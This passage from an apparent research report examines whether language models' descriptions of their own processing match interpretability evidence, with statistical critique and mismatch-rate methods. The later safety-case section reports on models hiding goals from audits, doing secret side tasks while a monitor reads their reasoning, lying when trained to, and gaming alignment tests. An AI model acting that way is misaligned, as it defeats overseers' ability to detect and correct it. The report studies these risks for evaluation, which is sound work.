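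A step that changes nothing could still be a real check, since checking a correct answer should leave it alone. To find out, a tester can plant an error just before the model verifies its work. If the model usually finds the error, "I checked this" is informative even though most of its checks change nothing. If it writes "verified" and keeps the error, the word gives the user no information about the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* describes failures of the second kind, in which a model ignored its own verification steps and gave wrong answers.

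## Words models invent for their own processing

People know roughly what "I'm stuck" means, so someone checking the claim can work out what it implies before looking inside the network. This is harder when a model makes up its own words. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B described its processing with "cerebroflux", "nexarion" and "echoflux". Other models use ordinary words, such as "shimmer" or "surge", in senses that nobody has defined. A reader can't work out from the usual meaning of "shimmer" what would have to happen in a transformer for the description to be true.

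A checker could instead start with the data and look for cases where a model writes a word such as "loop" more often when some property of its activations is high. The word may then refer to that property, even if the model couldn't explain it. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) reported several such matches in two open models.

### A thousand observations in one response

Dadfar, an independent researcher, asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing in a single response, starting from the question "What are you?" One of these observations, which Dadfar calls "pulls", reads "A gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing emerges." The model probably stopped well short of 1,000. Dadfar excluded some responses longer than 10,000 characters because the model had started repeating itself, and 1,000 observations would fit within that length only if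 they averaged at most ten characters each.

Dadfar then counted words from several families in each response. The "loop" family also includes "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical", and the "surge" family includes "intensify", "crescendo" and "spike". The families don't include invented words like "cerebroflux", so the study is about familiar words used in an unfamiliar way.

For each response, Dadfar also summarised the activations at layer 5 of 80 with statistics such as these:

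- Autocorrelation measures how closely the activations at one token resemble those at the next.
- Maximum norm is the size of the largest activation in the response.
- Norm variability measures how much that size changes from token to token.
- Low-frequency spectral power measures slow swings in the activations, spread over many tokens.

The analysis correlates word counts with these statistics across 50 responses. As a control, Dadfar had the model write about outside subjects that call for the same words, such as roller coasters, knitting and highway interchanges for "loop". Each family had 25 control texts, five on each of five subjects. Dadfar argues that if "loop" tracks autocorrelation only when the model describes itself, the match can't come from the word alone.

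Dadfar repeated the procedure with Qwen 2.5 32B at layer 8. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from the study's correlations and sample sizes.

| Model and word family | Statistic | r, describing itself | r, describing other things | z for the difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Llama, "surge" | Maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.39 |
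| Qwen, "mirror" | Low-frequency spectral power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Low-frequency spectral power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

Dadfar counts four of the five correlations as specific to self-description. The exception is "surge", whose correlation was at least as strong in texts about ocean waves and electrical systems.

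Even if taken at face value, these correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.44 means that autocorrelation accounts for about 19% of the variation in "loop" counts, so a reader couldn't infer much from the word's appearance in a single response.

Most of the words also don't describe the statistics they correlate with. "Loop" is a reasonable name for activations that keep resembling one another, but "mirror" correlates with slow swings, which nothing about a mirror suggests, and "expand" correlates with the same statistic. The matches don't carry over between models either. Both models write "loop", but Dadfar reports a match for it only in Llama. If the matches are real, a checker would need a separate dictionary for each model.

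"Mirror" could be connected to slow swings even though no human reader would guess it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, on examples of a chosen concept. The model could then describe what the word meant to it. To test a description, the researchers put it in a prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the new word. Some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to people but affect the model in similar ways. But Hewitt and colleagues know what their words stand for because they trained the connection, while Dadfar has to infer it from correlations.

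### Testing the difference itself

To claim that "loop" is specific to self-description is to claim that one correlation is larger than another. Dadfar tested each correlation against zero and found p = 0.002 for self-descriptions and p = 0.82 for the control. But a significant result and a non-significant one can easily come from the same underlying correlation, so the two need a direct comparison. Fisher's transformation makes this possible by converting a correlation to a scale on which its error depends only on the sample size:

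z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This turns 0.44 into 0.472 and 0.05 into 0.050. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives:

z = (0.472 − 0.050) / √(1/(50 − 3) + 1/(25 − 3)) = 0.422 / 0.258 ≈ 1.6

If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about 10% of the time. The "loop" data therefore don't settle whether the match is specific to self-description.

The control was too small to settle this. With 25 texts, the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.05 runs from −0.35 to 0.44, which is the correlation found in the self-descriptions. The control had only about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation that large. Dadfar defends the control on the grounds that 25 texts have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 and that 0.05 is far below that, but the correlation it had to rule out was 0.44. Distinguishing 0.44 from 0.05 with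 80% power would take about 90 responses in each condition.

An equivalence test is a better way to argue that an effect is absent, because it shows that any effect is smaller than a stated limit. Ferrara used one in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) after finding that eight open models did no better than guessing when asked whether their computation had changed. With 11,216 pairs of trials, Ferrara could show that any advantage over guessing was less than 0.15 percentage points. Twenty-five control texts are too few to support a limit nearly that small.

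The difference is much clearer for Qwen's "mirror", with a z of about 3.2. The correlation almost certainly differed between Qwen's self-descriptions and its control texts, even allowing for the nine matches that Dadfar tested. The formula overstates the certainty somewhat because it treats the control texts as independent, when they came in groups of five on the same subject.

It is unclear whether self-description caused the difference, because the texts also differed in format. The self-descriptions were numbered lists of short observations, while the roller coaster text that Dadfar quotes is an essay. The subject probably also had a large effect on how often particular words appeared in the control, since an essay about roller coasters is likely to mention loops.

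Elsewhere in the study, Dadfar used a better-matched format and asked commercial models for 1,500 pulls about a forest at dawn. The responses ended with words like "canopy", "moss" and "dew" and contained no introspective vocabulary. Asking for a thousand numbered observations of a roller coaster would keep the same format and still produce many uses of the word "loop".

### Length, repetition and the word "pull"

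Dadfar also tested ten ordinary words, including "the" and "that", against the activation statistics. "Pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop". Dadfar treats "pull" as a special case because the method uses it to label list items, so it follows the structure of the output by design. But if a list label tracks autocorrelation, then autocorrelation may depend on how the model laid out its text, and "loop" might track it for the same reason.

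Across the ordinary words and statistics, 16 of 50 tests were nominally significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Dadfar attributes the excess mainly to spectral power, which grows with the length of the text. But if spectral power counts as one statistic, it was tested only ten times, once per word, so it can explain at most ten of the 16 significant results.

Response length could also affect the "loop" result, because Dadfar used raw counts and longer responses tend to contain more of every word. Dadfar chose not to correct for length, arguing that a model writes more when it examines itself more deeply, so length is a consequence of introspection. Even if that is true, it doesn't help establish what "loop" refers to, because any word that becomes more common in longer responses could show the same correlation.

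A partial correlation estimates how much of the match would remain among responses of equal length. If c is the "loop" count, a is autocorrelation and l is length, it is:

partial r = (r_ca − r_cl · r_al) / √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_al²))

If response length correlated at 0.5 with both the count and autocorrelation, controlling for length would reduce the correlation between them from 0.44 to 0.25, which is not significant with 50 responses. If length correlated at 0.6 with both, the correlation would fall to about 0.13. These correlations with length are hypothetical, but anyone could calculate the real ones from Dadfar's archived runs.

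Dadfar did correct for length with "surge" in the control texts, which lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.58. In Qwen, the correlation between "resonance" and medium-speed swings fell from 0.45 to −0.04 when Dadfar divided the swings by the number of tokens, which Dadfar reported as a null result. The correlations for "mirror" and "expand" barely changed under the same correction, and no ordinary word then correlated above 0.13. Length is therefore a weaker objection to "mirror" and "expand" than to "loop".

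Dadfar's main defence of the "loop" result is that the control texts were longer and contained nine times as many "loop" words, but still showed no correlation. The control had only 25 texts on five subjects, so the lack of correlation could be due to chance. A larger control would make this defence persuasive.

Repetition is another possible explanation. A model that starts repeating itself will keep producing similar activations because the text is similar, and if the repeated phrase is "recursive loop", the count will rise too. "Loop" would then be a fair description of something visible in the text, so it would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. This explanation is more likely because the activations were taken after only five of 80 layers, where they probably still depend heavily on the current token and its neighbours.

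### What prompts and steering change

The vocabulary also depends on how the prompt describes the model. Dadfar first ran the protocol on Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. With a neutral prompt, all 34 responses ended with a word suggesting experience, such as "wondering" or "presence". When the prompt described the model as "just processing", 91% of 37 responses ended with a mechanical word. "Process" alone ended nine of 20.

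In Llama 70B, the dismissive prompt lowered Dadfar's score for the density of introspective vocabulary from 13.84 to 10.50. Dadfar suggests that a "permission gate" controls how much self-description reaches the output. The model may instead have adopted the language of its prompt, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a forum post by the researchers who asked Qwen about injected concepts, reports that vague or poetic prompt text about resonance and echoes made the model more likely to report an injection, about as much as accurate explanations did. A word such as "resonance" in a model's response may therefore come from the prompt in some cases and from an internal state in others.

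Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all produced words like "shimmer", "loop" and "resonance". Dadfar takes this as evidence of something deeper, arguing that models with different training data should have chosen different words. This argument seems weak because developers train on much of the same public text, which includes a good deal of writing about machine minds and, by now, a good deal written by language models.

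Dadfar then tried to increase introspective vocabulary by steering, using a direction found by comparing activations for the word "glint" in self-referential and descriptive passages. Adding this direction to Llama 70B raised the score from 13.84 to 16.59 with the neutral prompt and from 10.50 to 13.55 with the dismissive one. Overall, changing the prompt had about twice the effect of steering. Steering the 8B model with five random directions produced only detached, third-person analysis, so the effect probably isn't a general result of disturbing the network.

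What the direction represents is less clear. Dadfar took it from the last layer but applied it at layer 5, and a direction may not mean the same thing after dozens of layers have transformed the activations. The direction also responded to wording. On 40 new prompts, it separated introspective prompts from others with one exception, a question about computer processors that used "processing" many times. The steering results show that the direction makes Llama write more in an introspective style, but they don't show that what it writes is accurate.

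The evidence for "shimmer" comes entirely from steering, since the word appeared in some steered responses but in no ordinary ones. Across 70 pairs of responses, one steered and one not, the increase in "shimmer" correlated at 0.36 with the increase in norm variability. Dadfar concludes that this "closes the causal loop", because steering raised variability and variability predicted the word. But steering could have caused both changes separately, for example by disrupting the text. Most pairs also showed no change in "shimmer", so the correlation depends on a minority of pairs. To support the causal claim, researchers would have to change the variability by some other means and see whether the use of "shimmer" changed too.

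### A failed replication

Less than six weeks after Dadfar archived the study, another researcher published *Replication Data* (2026), a dataset with code that reports a failure to replicate it. The correlations did not hold after a correction for length, and they did not hold across models. Long responses did settle into limit cycles, in which the output keeps returning to the same sequence, and their vocabulary narrowed. *Replication Data* attributes both effects to writing at length, whatever the subject.

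We would expect this if length and repetition explain Dadfar's result. The replication is a dataset, not a full paper, but it deserves considerable weight because it includes the correction the original "loop" analysis most needed.

In forum comments under the name ZackDadfar, Dadfar argues that a systematic match between words and activations is "harder to explain as pure noise", and promises a longer technical breakdown. As of late March 2026, Dadfar had not addressed the failed replication in those comments. Ruling out noise also would not answer the main objection, because length and repetition would produce a systematic match too.

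Dadfar is fairly open about the study's limits. The study did not preregister the word families or the matches, tested only one opening question, and ran Llama 70B with its weights rounded to four bits, which may alter the activations. It also did not test the Qwen results causally. Dadfar accepts that the matches don't show that models know what they are doing in any meaningful sense, and proposes examining the matches within single responses.

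### A test within single responses

Every correlation in the study treats a whole response as one data point, so a response with highly repetitive activations in its first half and mentions of loops only in its second half would still count as a match. Comparisons within a response would show whether "loop" appears near the places where autocorrelation is high, as it should if the word describes a passing state.

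Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, show one way to run this kind of test. They asked eight open models to rate four of their own states, such as happiness and focus, after every turn of 100 conversations. They compared each rating with a probe for the same state, using a statistical model that allowed each conversation its own level and trend. Separating out the trends mattered because, for three of the four states, ratings rose over the conversation while the probe readings fell.

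Martorell and Bianchi also tested whether each rating tracked the state it was meant to measure. The rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Even asking about the length of the previous response shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations. Dadfar's approach has the advantage of avoiding that problem, because it counts words in running text.

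A researcher could combine the strengths of both studies as follows.

1. Before collecting any data, register the word families, the statistic, the layer, the length of the windows and the rule for excluding repetitive responses.
2. Collect at least 90 responses in which the model makes numbered observations about itself, and as many in the same format about outside things that loop. Use the same mix of neutral and dismissive prompts in both sets where the prompt allows it.
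3. Divide each response into windows of, say, 200 tokens. Count the "loop" words in each window and measure autocorrelation in the window before it, so that the words can't produce the activations they are supposed to describe.
4. Fit the following model to each set, with a separate baseline for each response to absorb differences in overall length:

 count in window w = baseline + b · (autocorrelation in window w − 1) + c · (position) + d · (repetition in the earlier text) + error

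5. Compare b between the two sets directly. Repeat the analysis with "pull" and "surge", and with the "loop" counts shuffled among the windows of each response.
6. Train a second predictor on the earlier text alone, in the spirit of Ferrara's text-only observer, and measure whether adding the activations improves its predictions.

If b is clearly larger for self-descriptions and the activations improve on the text-only predictor, "loop" provides information that a careful reader of the transcript doesn't have. Steering could then test whether raising autocorrelation makes the model write "loop" more often. If b is about the same in both sets, "loop" is like "surge" and provides no special information about the model. If an equivalence test shows that b falls within the range around zero that the researcher registered as negligible, checkers can stop treating "loop" as a report of autocorrelation.

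## Estimating how often descriptions are wrong

Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku described a carry it apparently never made covers a single sum. A developer deciding whether to rely on a model's descriptions of its own processing also needs to know how often they are wrong. The mismatch rate is the share of tested component claims that the mechanistic evidence contradicts:

mismatch rate = contradicted / (contradicted + supported)

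The denominator of the error rate excludes claims that nobody could test. If they counted as supported, a model would look more accurate the less a checker could examine it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a similar rule for fact-checking. An AI verifier labels each claim in an answer supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and the last three labels don't count as support.

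### Sorting the claims

A test can fail to confirm a claim without contradicting it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that the models also used the sentence internally when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction fitted to the sentence's content had a clear effect at the explanation stage, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

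Eftekharizadeh treats such a result as "not established" because the model might use the sentence in a way the experiment couldn't detect. A claim with that result belongs with the untestable claims in a count of mismatches.

The rate also depends on how the checker splits each description into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that a standard score for factual accuracy changed with the splitting method. With one method, only 86% of the resulting claims followed from the original sentence. A second person should therefore remove any claim that the model's words don't imply. It also helps to report the share of descriptions with at least one contradicted claim, which depends less on how finely the checker splits them.

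A model's mismatch rate could fall without any improvement in accuracy if its descriptions became vaguer, because fewer of its claims would be testable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), rewarding true, checkable statements and penalising false ones made activation verbalizers more accurate, but with extended training their output became vague and full of hedges. The share of untestable claims should therefore always appear next to the mismatch rate.

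### Why published figures don't supply a rate

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often models' metaphors fail to match interpretability evidence across several kinds of metaphor. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares models' explanations with interpretability results on three types of question, but the explanations are literal and the models were trained to give them. Martorell and Bianchi covered four kinds of state, but measured how closely ratings followed probe readings. Even where they found a significant positive association, the probe reading taken before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings on average.

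Eftekharizadeh's study comes closer to estimating how often descriptions are wrong. In three of four models, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert's supposed opinion, and in the fourth 6.4% did. These figures cover only one cause, and an explanation can omit a cause without naming a wrong one.

Averaging the existing figures wouldn't help, because they measure different things. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a detection rate of about 20%, but only for trials in which researchers had interfered with the model, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. The open models that Ferrara tested scored 0.50, the level of guessing, but that doesn't mean half of their reports were wrong. A model that always answered "nothing changed" would also score 0.50, and it would be wrong half the time in an experiment that altered half the runs but almost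 never in ordinary use.

A correlation doesn't show how often a description is wrong. *When Models Examine Themselves* reports a correlation of 0.44 for "loop" but gives no rule for deciding when the word was wrong. A model that always rated two points too high could have a perfect correlation even though every rating was wrong.

Accuracy scores depend on the number of possible answers. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which Llama 3 70B sorted cases into three groups by how strongly its stored knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt. On one version of the task, the model was right 46% of the time. It would probably have scored lower with ten groups instead of three.

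Single cases can't show how often descriptions are wrong, because they aren't a sample from a known total. Four of the seven verdicts on the demon transcript are "wrong" or "probably wrong", but Anthropic published that transcript because it was strange, so that fraction can't be applied to other transcripts.

### A worked example

Suppose a team draws 100 component claims from a random sample of one assistant's transcripts. The team can test 60 of them, and the evidence supports 42 and contradicts 18. The mismatch rate among the testable claims is 18/60, or 30%.

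Another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval estimates how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of tested claims and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the evidence contradicts 18 of 60 claims, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is about 20% to 43%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval or a Bayesian one for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If the evidence contradicted none of the 60 claims, it would give 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 6%.

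Neither interval accounts for the 40 untestable claims. If all of them were right, the error rate among all 100 claims would be 18%, and if all were wrong, it would be 58%. Sampling error widens this range to about 12% to 67%. The untestable claims may not resemble the tested ones, because current tools work best on claims about single concepts and short calculations. Claims about long, diffuse processes are harder to test and may well be wrong more often.

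### Correcting for the tools' mistakes

The 30% also includes errors by the tools and the people using them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the team's procedure contradicts. Specificity is the share of right claims that it supports. If M is the true mismatch rate, the procedure will contradict this share of the claims:

observed rate = sensitivity × M + (1 − specificity) × (1 − M)

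The first term counts wrong claims that the procedure catches, and the second counts right claims that it contradicts by mistake. Solving for M gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

M = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, M is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. About 17 of the 60 claims are wrong, and the procedure contradicts about 14 of them. It also contradicts about 4 of the 43 right ones, for a total of 18.

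The answer changes quickly as specificity falls.

| Specificity (sensitivity 80%, observed rate 30%) | Corrected mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 33% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 85% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 75% | 9% |
| 70% | 0% |

At 70% specificity, false contradictions alone would account for all 18. Below 70%, the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed specificity doesn't fit the data. Lower sensitivity raises the corrected rate, which would be 40% with sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 90%.

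Specificity matters most when the observed rate is low. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people, and the one false positive among them accounted for much of the correction.

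### Measuring sensitivity and specificity

To measure a procedure's accuracy, researchers need cases in which they already know what happened inside the model. They can create these by planting a state or a decision process in the model, then writing some descriptions that match it and some that don't. They should put the descriptions through the whole procedure, including the human judgements.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did something similar for an activation verbalizer, using models that each had a known planted word. The verbalizer rarely mentioned a word planted in a different model, except for generic words such as "book". In one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the outputs for models with other planted words. A checker that relied on this verbalizer alone would therefore accept a false claim to be thinking about books 40% of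 the time. The procedure's sensitivity for that claim would be only 60%, so using one pair of figures for all claims could be badly misleading.

A verbalizer's reconstruction score can't replace this kind of test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose initial training taught it to make implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder (0.68 against 0.70), but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

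The known cases add uncertainty of their own. If the team estimated sensitivity from 50 wrong descriptions and specificity from 50 right ones, the standard error of M would be:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + M² · Se(1 − Se)/50 + (1 − M)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/50) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the observed rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the standard error is 0.098, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 48%. The specificity term is about 3.5 times as large as the sensitivity term, so most of the extra known cases should be right descriptions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten cases of each kind, right and wrong, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

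The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also fails when an insensitive procedure flags nothing, since no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that missed about four in five problems with customer-service-style agents and flagged none in one batch. The study also warns against measuring sensitivity on one unit and the rate on another. For a mismatch rate, both should be measured per component claim, not per transcript.

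Often nobody knows the sensitivity or the specificity. Edwards and colleagues advise trying a range of plausible values for each and discarding combinations that don't fit the observed rate. If sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 95% and specificity from 80% to 98%, an observed rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate between 13% and 48%. The team should then publish that range.

Epidemiologists also have methods for diseases with no definitive test, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes. One approach is to apply several imperfect tests to the same cases and estimate the tests' accuracy along with the true rate. Simple versions assume the tests make independent mistakes. This assumption is doubtful for interpretability tools, since a probe and a verbalizer reading the same layer could both miss a state held elsewhere.

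### Which descriptions get counted

Researchers and companies tend to publish striking transcripts, in which the model was absurdly wrong or its metaphor fit surprisingly well, so an error rate estimated from them could be too high or too low. Answer thrashing was very rare, but the demon episode is far better known than any ordinary remark like "let me check that".

Research on ape language had the same problem. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues use this comparison to criticise research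 on scheming by AI systems, and ask researchers who present an example of a behaviour to also report how often it occurred.

Estimating how often models' descriptions mismatch the interpretability evidence requires choosing transcripts at random before anyone reads them. Volunteered descriptions and answers to leading questions also need separate rates because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, models may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis they are given.

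Claims from the same transcript are not independent evidence, because a model that misreads its situation once may get every claim in the following paragraph wrong for the same reason. Suppose the 60 tested claims came from 20 transcripts, three from each, and verdicts within a transcript correlated at 0.5. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so the 60 claims give about as much information as 30 independent ones. The Wilson interval then widens from 20–43% to about 17–48%. The effect can be larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

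A bootstrap can account for both variation between transcripts and the tools' errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often reviewers of the same paper made similar points. It redrew its 82 papers at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and each time also redrew the sensitivity and specificity of its AI classifier before applying the Rogan–Gladen formula. A checker could redraw whole transcripts in the same way.

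### Raters who make the metaphor fit

Human raters can interpret a metaphor to fit whatever the interpretability tools found. Suppose a model calls its reasoning "muddy". A rater may take this to mean "crowded" if an attribution graph shows many competing paths, or "faint" if it shows only weak features, and would count the claim as supported in both cases.

The best protection is to write down the component claims before anyone looks inside the network. Eftekharizadeh also fixed every measure, control and decision rule in advance and analysed the final test data only once.

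Raters should also work blind. A checker can mix decoys in with the real pairs without telling the raters which are which. Each decoy pairs a description with findings from an unrelated transcript. If raters judge many decoys to be supported, the translations are too loose. A few decoys will fit by chance, so someone should screen those out before the rating starts.

At least two raters should judge every claim separately. Suppose that, in the example, both raters call 13 of the 60 claims contradicted and 37 supported, and they split evenly on the other 10. They agree on 83% of claims, but each called 30% contradicted, so they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

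κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. At 0.60, the raters disagree often enough that the team should examine the ten disputed claims. Depending on how those are resolved, the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The raters could share a bias even if kappa were high, so the team should report the decoy results alongside it.

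## What self-description can support in a safety case

If a developer asks a model before release whether it has any hidden goals and the model says no, the value of that answer depends on what the developer wants to use it to prove. Even a well-measured mismatch rate is not enough to decide what the developer should do with the answer.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to sabotage our research". It then gives narrower claims that would together make the main claim true, evidence for each, and an argument for why they are enough. This structure lets a reviewer suppose that any piece of evidence is wrong and see which claims fail.

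### Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model that blamed a demon for its wrong answer. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model misusing its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company judges this risk "very low but not negligible", based on its safeguards and four claims about the model. It also lists findings that would cast doubt on the argument. The report calls a goal "coherent" if the model pursues it consistently across many situations.

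| Claim | Some of the evidence | A finding that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Wide use of earlier models without warning signs | A new model trained on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes |
| Anthropic's assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, interpretability, outside testing | Major new concerns in an updated assessment |
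| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | An 18% success rate at secret side tasks while a monitor could read its reasoning | A deliberately misaligned model that gets past every audit method |
| Opus 4.6 can't reason covertly or plan well enough to do great harm under the safeguards | Weak results on hard problems without written reasoning | A success rate above 60% at the same secret side tasks |

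Anthropic does not use the model's own denials to support any of these claims. It has "little confidence" that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately, even in the text it writes while working on a problem. But Anthropic still relies on that text, because a model reasons at length by writing down each step and using it as input for the next. Information left out of the text can't be used in that chain. The network can still use that information within its computation for each token, but Anthropic thinks this permits only much simpler reasoning.

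Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase to check whether the wording contained a private code, and the model did no worse. It benefited slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so some useful computation leaves no readable trace. Without writing out any reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the maths problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, it solved about half of those that take a person 3.3 minutes.

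Used this way, the text is where the model works out its answer, so the argument requires the model to need the text but not to be honest. This part of the case will get weaker as Claude models get better at solving problems without the text.

The safety case uses models' statements about themselves at one point. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and those trained to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. Another model, with a hidden objective, kept confessing until the researchers added intensive adversarial training. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a model that deceives subtly. However, the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the second result also means that training can stop a model from confessing an objective without removing the objective.

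### When limited ability carries the argument

By August 2026, Anthropic had expanded the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which makes eight claims about misalignment and separates known problems from those that might be pervasive but undiscovered. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Specific objections from Claude could be useful because a reader can check them, but its approval would be weak evidence, since a model with the problems in question would also have reason to approve.

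Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

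Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly lightweight review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR (2026) had used more evidence in its March review of the Opus 4.6 case, including its own measurements of the model's abilities.

If a safety case rests mainly on a model's limited ability, developers will need more evidence of other kinds as models become more capable. They may be tempted to use what models state about their own goals as some of that evidence. More developers will face that choice because OpenAI also introduced safety cases in November 2026, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

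Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She also thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. Asking a model directly about its goals is probably among the easiest tests to game, because the model only has to produce the right sentence.

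### What a denial is worth

When a model describes itself, developers can treat a denial as evidence that a problem is absent, follow up an admission as a lead, or count the report as one line of evidence among several. A model's admissions can be valuable leads even when its denials are nearly useless as evidence.

The worth of a statement depends on how often the model makes it when the state is present and how often when the state is absent. Bayes' rule uses these two probabilities to update the odds, meaning the probability that the state is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

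odds after = odds before × P(statement | present) / P(statement | absent)

Suppose a model reports a state 20% of the time when the state is present and almost never when it is absent. Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts at about that 20% rate. Before asking, a reviewer puts the probability of the state at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The model denies the state 80% of the time when it is present and nearly 100% of the time when it is absent, so a denial multiplies the odds by 0.8 and lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%.

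An admission can move the probability much further, depending on the false-alarm rate.

| Reports when present | Reports when absent | Probability after a denial | Probability after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 8% | 96% |
| 20% | 1% | 8% | 69% |
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 43% |
| 42% | 20% | 7% | 19% |

The first three rows all fit Lindsey's injection experiment, which had too few control trials to tell them apart. The last row uses his results from the version without an explanation of the experiment. In that version, a "yes" was weaker evidence of an injection because the model also said "yes" so often without one.

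For a denial to lower the probability that a state is present from 10% to 1%, the model would have to report the state about 91% of the time when it was present. Repeated questioning can make up for a lower reporting rate if the answers are independent. At a rate of 20%, ten independent denials would lower the probability from 10% to about 1%. But if the model can always report one kind of state in five and can never report the others, the first denial rules out the kind it can report, and the next nine leave the probability at 8%.

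### Following up an admission

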